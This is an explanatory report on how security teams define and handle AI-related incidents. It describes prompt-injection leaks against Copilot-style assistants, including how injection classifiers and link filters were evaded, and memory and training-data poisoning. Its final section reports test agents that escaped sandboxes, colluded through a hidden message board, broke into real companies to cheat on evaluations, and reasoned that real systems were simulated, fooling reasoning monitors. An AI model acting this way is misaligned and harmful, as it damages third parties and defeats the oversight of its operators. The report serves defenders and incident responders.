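# AI-aware incident reporting and the readiness of security teams for AI-specific incidents

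## How do security teams handle incidents, and what counts as an AI incident?

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from security incidents. Companies, hospitals and governments developed it to deal with people who break into computers, and most of their procedures still assume an intruder. But incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) can happen without a break-in. Someone can make an AI system act against its owner by writing text that the system will read. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, can also do damage that nobody asked for. AI-aware incident reporting means recognising these incidents and recording them well enough for other people to act on the record.

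In larger organisations, two groups share the ordinary work. Analysts in the security operations centre (SOC) monitor networks, computers and user accounts, often around the clock, and sort through alerts from monitoring software. Many alerts turn out to be harmless. When one does not, the incident response team takes over. Its incident handlers confirm that something has happened, collect evidence, limit the damage, look for the cause and get systems running again. Many organisations outsource one or both groups. Often only senior managers can decide to shut down a critical service, and lawyers, press officers and the personnel department join in when needed.

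Security teams protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, so a thief who copies a customer database breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without permission, so a clerk who secretly changes the figures in a ledger breaches it. Availability means that users can get the information when they need it. Ransomware takes away availability by encrypting an organisation's files so that a gang can demand payment for the key. It often breaches confidentiality too, because the gang copies the files first.

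### The cycle from preparation to recovery

The standard American guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. The previous revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues no longer treat response as a separate job that begins with an alert. They divide the work into six functions. Govern, identify and protect make up preparation, which is continuous, while detect, respond and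 recover make up the response itself. Teams apply lessons to preparation as soon as they learn them.

To prepare for incidents, an organisation writes a policy that defines an incident and names who may disconnect or shut down equipment. It keeps logs, makes backups and checks that it can restore from them. It may also write playbooks, which set out the steps and decisions for common types of incident, such as ransomware or a stolen account. Teams can then rehearse, for example in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through their decisions in an invented incident.

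During detection, the security team works out which events are incidents. The guide defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. Only some adverse events are incidents, and the team declares an incident when the facts meet criteria that the organisation has already defined. These criteria are important for AI because an event that meets none of them doesn't trigger a response.

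Once the team has declared an incident, it estimates the severity and sorts the case by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service. It prioritizes cases rather than taking them in order of arrival, because resources are short and some incidents are far worse than others. Handlers try to reconstruct what happened while they also try to stop it. These aims can conflict, because watching an intruder for longer teaches the team more but also gives the intruder more time inside the system. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing before removing its cause, for instance by cutting an infected laptop off from the network. In eradication, handlers then remove the cause by deleting the malware, disabling the breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses that let the attacker in.

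Recovery returns the systems to normal. Staff check the backups for signs of tampering before using them, restore essential services in the right order, and keep monitoring the restored systems. Someone then declares the recovery over, using criteria set in advance.

Security teams document this work. While an incident is open, the team tracks a short summary of it, the indicators of compromise (technical traces that suggest an attack), the status and expected timing of each assigned action, and the next steps. During the investigation, the team also records the sequence of events, the equipment involved in each one, the weaknesses and attackers involved, and the root cause. A final after-action report describes the incident, the response and recovery, and the lessons. Nelson and colleagues tell teams to protect the integrity of these records and their provenance (the record of where a piece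 of data came from and which version it was). They do not always expect evidence to meet courtroom standards, because most malware cases never lead to a prosecution.

Every one of the seven sample incidents at the front of the guide has an attacker behind it.

### What an AI agent is made of

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce text. An agent is one or more models wrapped in software that lets them act.

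*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents, distinguishes agents from ordinary AI systems. An ordinary system performs a task, often in a single exchange, while an agent works towards a goal over many steps, most of which it chooses itself. An investigator therefore has to study the agent's whole trajectory rather than one input and one output. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and effects leading to the incident.

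A furniture retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent's context is the text the model is given at a particular moment, including the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and the result of the last step. Its memory is what it stores and reads back later, such as a note that this customer has complained twice before. Its tools are the operations it can use, such as looking up an order, sending an email or making a payment. Its permissions determine which accounts and data those tools can access and how much money they can pay out. The agent may also delegate, which means passing part of the job to a second agent along with the permissions needed for it.

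The agent is vulnerable through its context, where the retailer's instructions and a stranger's words both arrive as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell a command from a piece of information. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing hostile instructions in text that the AI system reads, so that the system follows them. For example, a customer could write, in white letters on a white background, that the agent should refund every order of the past year. The attacker needs somewhere to put the text, but doesn't need a password or control over the agent. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants false or hostile content in the information that the agent stores and reuses later, so the damage may come weeks after the message that caused it.

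### Four definitions

Since 2014, US law has defined a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that meets either of two conditions, whether or not anyone is harmed. The first is that it endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. The second is that it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable-use policies.

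The second definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is based on harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. It lists four kinds: harm to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Property includes an organisation's money and reputation, and "use" includes deliberate misuse. An event that has not caused harm but plausibly could is an AI hazard, a category that includes near-misses. Experts and officials deliberated for more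 than 18 months, according to the OECD's article *Name it to tame it*, and left each country free to decide how many of these incidents and hazards to regulate. EU law applies a similar harm test to the serious incidents that companies must report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with AI's help. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broad enough to include it, because money was lost through the use of an AI system. The scam did not require an attack on an AI system or an agent that disobeyed instructions.

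An AI security incident is a narrower category that covers events in which someone attacks or compromises an AI system. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, gives NIST's working definition. That definition takes the first half of the legal one, replaces the information system with the AI system, and adds other systems that the AI system enables or creates. Examples in the presentation include prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data.

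The newest definitions are from October 2026, and their official wording needs explaining. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) with "super intelligence" (SI). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order applies to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and uses the existing statutory definition of AI. The two terms therefore cover the same technology under the order, and the statutes still say AI. The new name is easy to misread because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

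The October text uses "SI control incident" for an incident involving AI agents of the kind already in use. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

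### One event under each definition

Suppose the retailer's agent is allowed to refund up to £200 per customer. It is told to clear a backlog before the weekend, finds an administrator's password in a shared file, uses it to lift the limit, and queues £9,000 in refunds. The bank's fraud check stops the payments before any money leaves. The table classifies this event and two variants, each with one fact changed. In the first, a customer used hidden text to tell the agent to use the password and lift the limit. In the second, the password had expired.

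| Definition | What decides it | As told | Hidden text gave the order | The password had expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity incident | Danger to information or systems, or a broken policy | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a policy violation |
| OECD AI incident | Actual harm | No, a hazard | No, a hazard | No, a hazard |
| AI security incident | An attack on the AI system | No | Yes | No |
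| US control incident | Uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits | Yes | No | No, a near-miss |

If the bank had released the money, the OECD's answer in the first two columns would change to "AI incident", and all other answers would stay the same.

The last row has a "no" for hidden text, even though the agent did exactly the same things, because NIST, NSA and CISA count an injected instruction as an instruction. Following an instruction from the wrong person is a security problem, and the definition reserves "control incident" for cases where the agent wasn't following anyone's instructions. Real cases may be harder to classify. If the hidden text had only asked for a large refund, and the agent had decided on its own to use the stolen password, the event would arguably be both a security problem and a control incident.

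The "yes" in the first row is also somewhat doubtful. An agent that borrows an administrator's password has clearly endangered the integrity of the payment system. Whether it has broken an acceptable-use policy depends on whether the policy was written to cover anyone other than employees. A SOC analyst reading the log would see a valid administrator login followed by a settings change.

### Target and source

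NIST, NSA and CISA describe a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The definitions differ because cybersecurity law is meant to protect information and the machines that hold it, while oversight of agents is meant to keep their actions within limits that people have set. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction between security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. They add that ordinary security reporting assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed. A control incident has no attacker to identify, and the party harmed may not be the operator whose agent caused the incident.

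An agent that leaves its test environment and enters another company's server has caused both a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. But many control incidents would involve no hacking. The three agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

There is little agreement on the terms beyond that point. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed one category for attacks on AI and another for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The retailer's event, as first described, involved no attacker and no harm, so it fits neither category and had no name until the October definition. At the same workshop, Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative sorted events into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but argued that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has guardrails.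 By that reasoning, a criminal who persuades a chatbot to fulfill a request it should have refused has caused a security incident, whereas Raunak and Cihon's scheme treats the same conversation as misuse and puts it in the same category as malfunctions.

Other sources categorize AI incidents differently. In-Q-Tel (2026), a not-for-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, uses "AI incident" for both unintentional failures, such as discrimination and user error, and intentional attacks, such as backdoors. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguished three roles for AI: the victim of an attack, a deceiver (for example, through a more convincing phishing email) and a force-multiplier that runs a whole campaign for an attacker. Only attacks on AI clearly met the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. Black Hills Information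 Security (2026), a firm that trains practitioners, put the lack of a concrete definition first on its list of challenges in AI incident response.

The disagreement matters to a SOC because someone has to write the criteria its analysts use to declare incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses in advance, but list severity scoring among the areas that still need work. Until a common scale exists, one firm can reasonably report an incident while another with identical events in its logs reports none.

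## Which incidents arise when people attack AI systems, misuse them or attack with them?

People cause AI-related incidents mainly by attacking an AI system, giving one confidential data, or using one to attack something else. A security team's existing playbooks help with all three, but to very different degrees. A person started each incident below, unlike the control incidents in which an agent acts without anyone's orders.

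### EchoLeak, a leak that began with an ordinary email

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files that an employee can open and answer questions about them. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot send some of that material out of the company. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

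*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like business correspondence but contains instructions meant for Copilot. The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search for relevant material brings the email into the model's context alongside the company's documents. The model then follows the attacker's instructions and puts sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer fetches the image automatically, and that request sends the details to the attacker. The employee sees at most a broken image, and the answer doesn't refer to the email because the attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention it.

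Intruders usually need malware on a victim's machine and a stolen password to open the victim's files. This attacker needed neither, because Copilot was already running with the employee's access. A scanner for malicious attachments would have found none in the email.

Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The researchers got past the classifier by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human reader, past the filter by writing the link in a form it didn't detect, and past the list by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service.

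Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft privately. Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring, completed it in May 2025, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install because the fix was on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so the only known leak was the researchers' demonstration. Under the OECD's definition, EchoLeak is therefore a hazard rather than an AI incident.

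Its severity is also debatable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Many teams use these scores to decide what to fix first.

### The same weakness in other assistants

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Copilot that preceded EchoLeak. That attack also started with an email, but the victim had to click a link in Copilot's answer. Researchers have since found similar flaws in several other assistants and agents.

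| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link in the answer | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot as usual | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Use it with a connected mailbox | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a genuine Microsoft link | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
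| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | Nothing | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 |

Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the finder's own account, explains that one click on a real Microsoft link was enough to start the leak, with no plugins and no further action by the user. The attacker had put instructions inside the link, and Copilot treated them as the user's request. The leak could continue after the user closed the chat, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site.

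Five months after that fix, Microsoft patched a flaw in its business Copilot product that started the same way, so the earlier fix had evidently not removed the weakness from both products. Varonis had found this flaw too, and named it SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). According to an account on the Cloud Security Alliance website, one click exposed emails, security codes, calendars and stored files.

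ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) was a flaw in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The security company Capsule Security found that an outsider could plant instructions in a form, which an agent would later process. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists an official fix and gives Microsoft's status as "not exploited". However, Claw Times, a minor news site, reported that Capsule Security could still extract data after the patch. If so, customers who closed the case when the patch arrived did so too early.

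The public record of ShareLeak would not help an analyst much. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) classifies it as command injection, a category much older than language models, and describes it as the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised person. The description does not use the words "prompt" or "agent".

Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the reports identifies a customer whom criminals robbed this way. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise find extensive academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in real operations. They explain that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. But they support this with studies from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer organisations had agents worth attacking.

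Victims may also not notice an attack. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email could make OpenAI's research agent collect inbox data and send it to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the victim's browser and company monitoring could have no trace of it. Varonis also describes Reprompt as invisible to corporate security controls, though Varonis sells data security and has an interest in saying so. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

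An ordinary data-breach playbook covers the last steps of responding to incidents like these. Once a team knows that data has left, it can work out whose data it was, notify people and bring in the lawyers. The playbook helps much less with the earlier steps, because the team has no malware sample to search for and no breached account to disable, and its logs may show only an assistant reading files it was allowed to read. The customer also can't repair the vendor's service. In the table above, vendors took between about seven weeks and five months to produce a fix, and until then a customer who knew about the flaw could only restrict the assistant or switch it off.

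### Memory, tools, training data and stolen models

Attackers can also target other parts of an AI system. Pustozerova and colleagues sort the known flaws by the part the attacker exploits. They put EchoLeak and ShareLeak under the agent's data, Reprompt under its context, and a 2025 flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) under its tools.

Memory poisoning is harder to clear up than an injected instruction in a single message. If a customer gets the furniture retailer's refund agent to store a note that the customer's account is exempt from the usual limit, restarting the agent doesn't help, because it reads the note again. A malware playbook covers a comparable problem by having handlers look for programs that the intruder set to restart by themselves. But the notes in a memory store are ordinary text, so someone has to judge whether they are true.

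Attackers can also trick an agent into using a malicious tool. Agents often choose tools by reading a short description of each, and the cybersecurity agencies of several English-speaking countries have warned that attackers can publish harmful tools with false, persuasive descriptions. Reed Smith, a law firm, calls this a key risk in its summary of their joint guidance, because an agent with broad permissions may then run the attacker's code. Playbooks for compromised software suppliers cover much of the response, since security teams already know how to identify a bad component, find every place where it is installed and remove it. The team must also check what the agent did with the tool, and what other agents received from it.

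Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. An attacker who can alter some of the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Handlers can't find a backdoor by reading the model's code, because the behaviour is spread across millions or billions of numbers. They may have to go back to an older version of the model or retrain it, and few recovery plans allow for either.

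If an intruder steals a model by copying its files from a server, the incident is data theft, and security teams can follow their ordinary playbook. In a less familiar form of model theft, a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. Each question looks like normal use by a paying customer, so only the volume and pattern of the questions could reveal the copying.

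### Data that employees give to AI tools

Confidential data can reach an AI company without any attack. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot for a summary sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. Security staff use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use without the organisation's approval.

In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved for this use. Its more than 12,000 rows included contact details and some health information about applicants to a housing programme for flood victims. The authority told the public in October, almost seven months later, and estimated that the upload affected up to 3,000 people. It had found no sign that the data had become public. It arranged for the state's cybersecurity agency to watch for the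 data online and gave staff clearer guidance on unapproved AI tools.

Staff can expose sensitive documents even when they have permission to use an AI tool. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting director of CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked for official use only. CISA blocked ChatGPT for most staff but had given the acting director an exception. Automated monitoring flagged the uploads, and the Department of Homeland Security reviewed whether they had done any harm. CISA said the use was short-term and limited.

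Uploading data to a chatbot against security policy can count as a cybersecurity incident under US law, but not as an AI security incident, because nobody attacked the chatbot.

An ordinary data-breach playbook covers most of the response. The team finds out what data left the organisation, whose it was and who must be told. Software that monitors for confidential files leaving the network can catch uploads to websites, as it did at CISA, at least on computers the organisation manages. Getting the data back is harder. If the employee used a private account, the employer may have no contract with the AI company, no record of the conversation and no way to delete it without the employee's help. The team will probably hear about fewer cases if it treats every such employee as a culprit.

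Employees who carelessly use private AI accounts for work can also expose that work to attackers. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) lists emails, holiday plans and work among the things people bring to such assistants. An attacker who used Reprompt against an employee's personal Copilot could have taken work material from a service that the employer did not monitor.

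### Intrusions carried out with AI agents

Criminals and state-backed hackers also use AI agents to break into ordinary computer systems. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, calls these tools agentic offensive frameworks, meaning software in which AI agents, running on language models, automate stages of a cyberattack. By then, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026), a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

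CISA's main finding is that the frameworks let attackers work faster and at a larger scale, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. They can attack more organisations and try more ways into each one.

The best documented framework is ARTEX. A developer published it in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays or permits someone to try to break into its systems. The user states a goal in plain language, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. Criminals were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

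ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to other companies' models. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose inexpensive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because these showed no visible guardrails when the user described the job as penetration testing. This kind of misuse is difficult for any model provider to stop, because an authorised tester and a criminal may send the same requests.

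In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (control of an account with special powers) in less than three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The FBI also describes a compromise affecting customers of a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, that involved more than 2,250 other customer accounts. It is unclear whether the attackers got into those accounts. The FBI's own file refers to access to them, while the version that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later refers only to attempted sign-ins.

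### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 26 October after a first investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, were disrupted for more than ten days. Taking the applications offline may have caused part of that disruption.

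The Commission would not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified it as ARTEX. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) also reports this. By 19 November, when the Commission publicly confirmed the attack, it had restored most of the applications and notified affected individuals. It had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. Its spokesperson would not say whether the attack was over.

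Apart from the identification of ARTEX, this account could describe an intrusion from ten years ago. It is a cybersecurity incident but not an AI security incident, so a team that labels only attacks on AI would file it with ordinary intrusions, and anyone later counting AI-assisted attacks would miss it.

### Have the techniques really stayed the same?

Most of the evidence supports CISA's view. The ways in that the FBI lists are mostly weak or leaked passwords, poorly protected cloud accounts and well-known types of web application flaw. Ordinary security software blocked some attempts to spread towards the servers that control a network's accounts. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

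The main counterexample is an Amazon report, cited by Greig, that Chinese hackers allegedly used another framework, Cairn, to discover a zero-day vulnerability while breaching universities in Asia. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. CISA's advice to install patches promptly would protect organisations less if agents began finding zero-days regularly. One alleged case doesn't show that this is happening, but it is a reason not to assume that "unchanged" will stay true.

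A large enough change in scale can also affect which systems are at risk. The FBI finds ARTEX particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications for employees. A human attacker with limited time might have skipped these. An organisation whose playbooks cover only its most important systems may have no playbook for the one an intruder enters through.

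### Fraud with AI's help

AI also helps criminals who deceive people rather than computers. The $25.6 million scam that fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee joined a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

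A payment-fraud playbook still applies once someone notices the fraud. The company calls its bank, tries to stop the transfers, informs the police and preserves the messages. Seeing a manager's face on a call is a common safeguard, but it is weaker proof of identity than it used to be. Calling the manager back on a number the company already has is still a good check.

### A familiar playbook with less time

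Agent-driven intrusions fit existing playbooks better than other incidents involving AI, because the team still has accounts to disable, machines to isolate and weaknesses to fix. The FBI also expects ARTEX's noisy traffic to set off alerts. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an announcement of 5 December, lists signs of an agent at work, including very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered passwords. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex", though attackers can change such labels.

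The difficulty is acting on the alert in time. The Commission took four days from detection to confirmation. It took protective steps in the meantime, but an intruder who needs three hours could finish long before a team that waits for confirmation responds. CISA therefore tells organisations to write and rehearse playbooks for these attacks, and to name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and tested in advance.

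Those steps depend on local knowledge. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos says that at a small water utility, the person who receives the alert at two in the morning may also have to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water.

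## Which incidents arise when an AI agent does something nobody asked for?

In a control incident, an AI agent breaches its operator's limits without instructions from anyone. Incident handlers usually ask who got in, which account the intruder used and how to shut the intruder out. These questions don't help much here, because the agent is the organisation's own system, using a valid account and access the organisation granted. Tracing a strange login to a company agent usually counts as an innocent explanation, so an analyst may close the alert when it needs further investigation.

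The closest match among older playbooks is the one for insider incidents, in which employees or contractors misuse their legitimate access. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 78% of 600 heads of information security surveyed by the security vendor Trellix include AI agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk. But investigators of an insider incident usually identify a person whose motives the employer can examine. An agent often works with an employee's own permissions, so its actions may be logged under the name of someone who had no idea what the agent was doing.

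The best-documented cases are from 2026. Most happened in tests of hacking ability, where the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary users get.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. In July 2026, agents in one test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

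These agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents read the board and refused to take part. The "GO" message was a kind of instruction, but it came from neither the operator nor an adversary, so the event still fits the American definition of a control incident.

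According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took passwords and other credentials, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account at another service to store material.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline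 and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The staff who handled the June alert correctly identified its source. Scanning from an unknown computer would have alarmed them, but scanning from an agent that OpenAI had told to practise hacking looked like part of its assigned task. They would have had to ask whether the agent was still within the limits of its test, not just whether an intruder was present.

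Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of internal accounts led OpenAI to investigate its own test again. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

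Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have" led to a faster response, though the wording in the technical report published the same day is "could have".

OpenAI has since shut down the model that drove the intrusion, isolated its test environments more strictly and begun setting clearer rules on who can stop a test. It has also expanded its use of monitors that check models' written reasoning and page staff when they find something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had refined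 its monitoring using hindsight from this incident, so catching the same behaviour again is a fairly easy test.

### The same incident from Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI, describes an attacker that used a swarm of AI agents. The company knew that the intruder was automated but not which model was involved, and it considered only a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It had good reason to look for a criminal, so it hired forensic specialists and reported the case to law enforcement.

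Hugging Face successfully handled the incident as a break-in. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its analysts used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The analysts then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own computers. On the commercial models, they had faced stricter safeguards than OpenAI's agents, which had been running with reduced ones.

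The investigation could not show that the attack was an accident, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, demanded that OpenAI release the details for others in the industry to study and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

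### Four cases in Anthropic's old test records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, though it couldn't immediately reach one of them. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

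In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
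- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

At first, Anthropic considered these events closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' values, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two problems: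 reasoning that favours whatever lets the task continue, and a willingness to risk harm to finish. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

The revision matters to anyone who investigates an agent because the written reasoning, though often the most readable record of what happened, can be wrong about why. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 run, those designed to review reasoning after the fact missed the incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

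The later assessment adds a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. The July search missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and is now investigating all four cases. The account of the Opus 4.7 incident is also more serious, now including bulk downloads of user data and deleted records.

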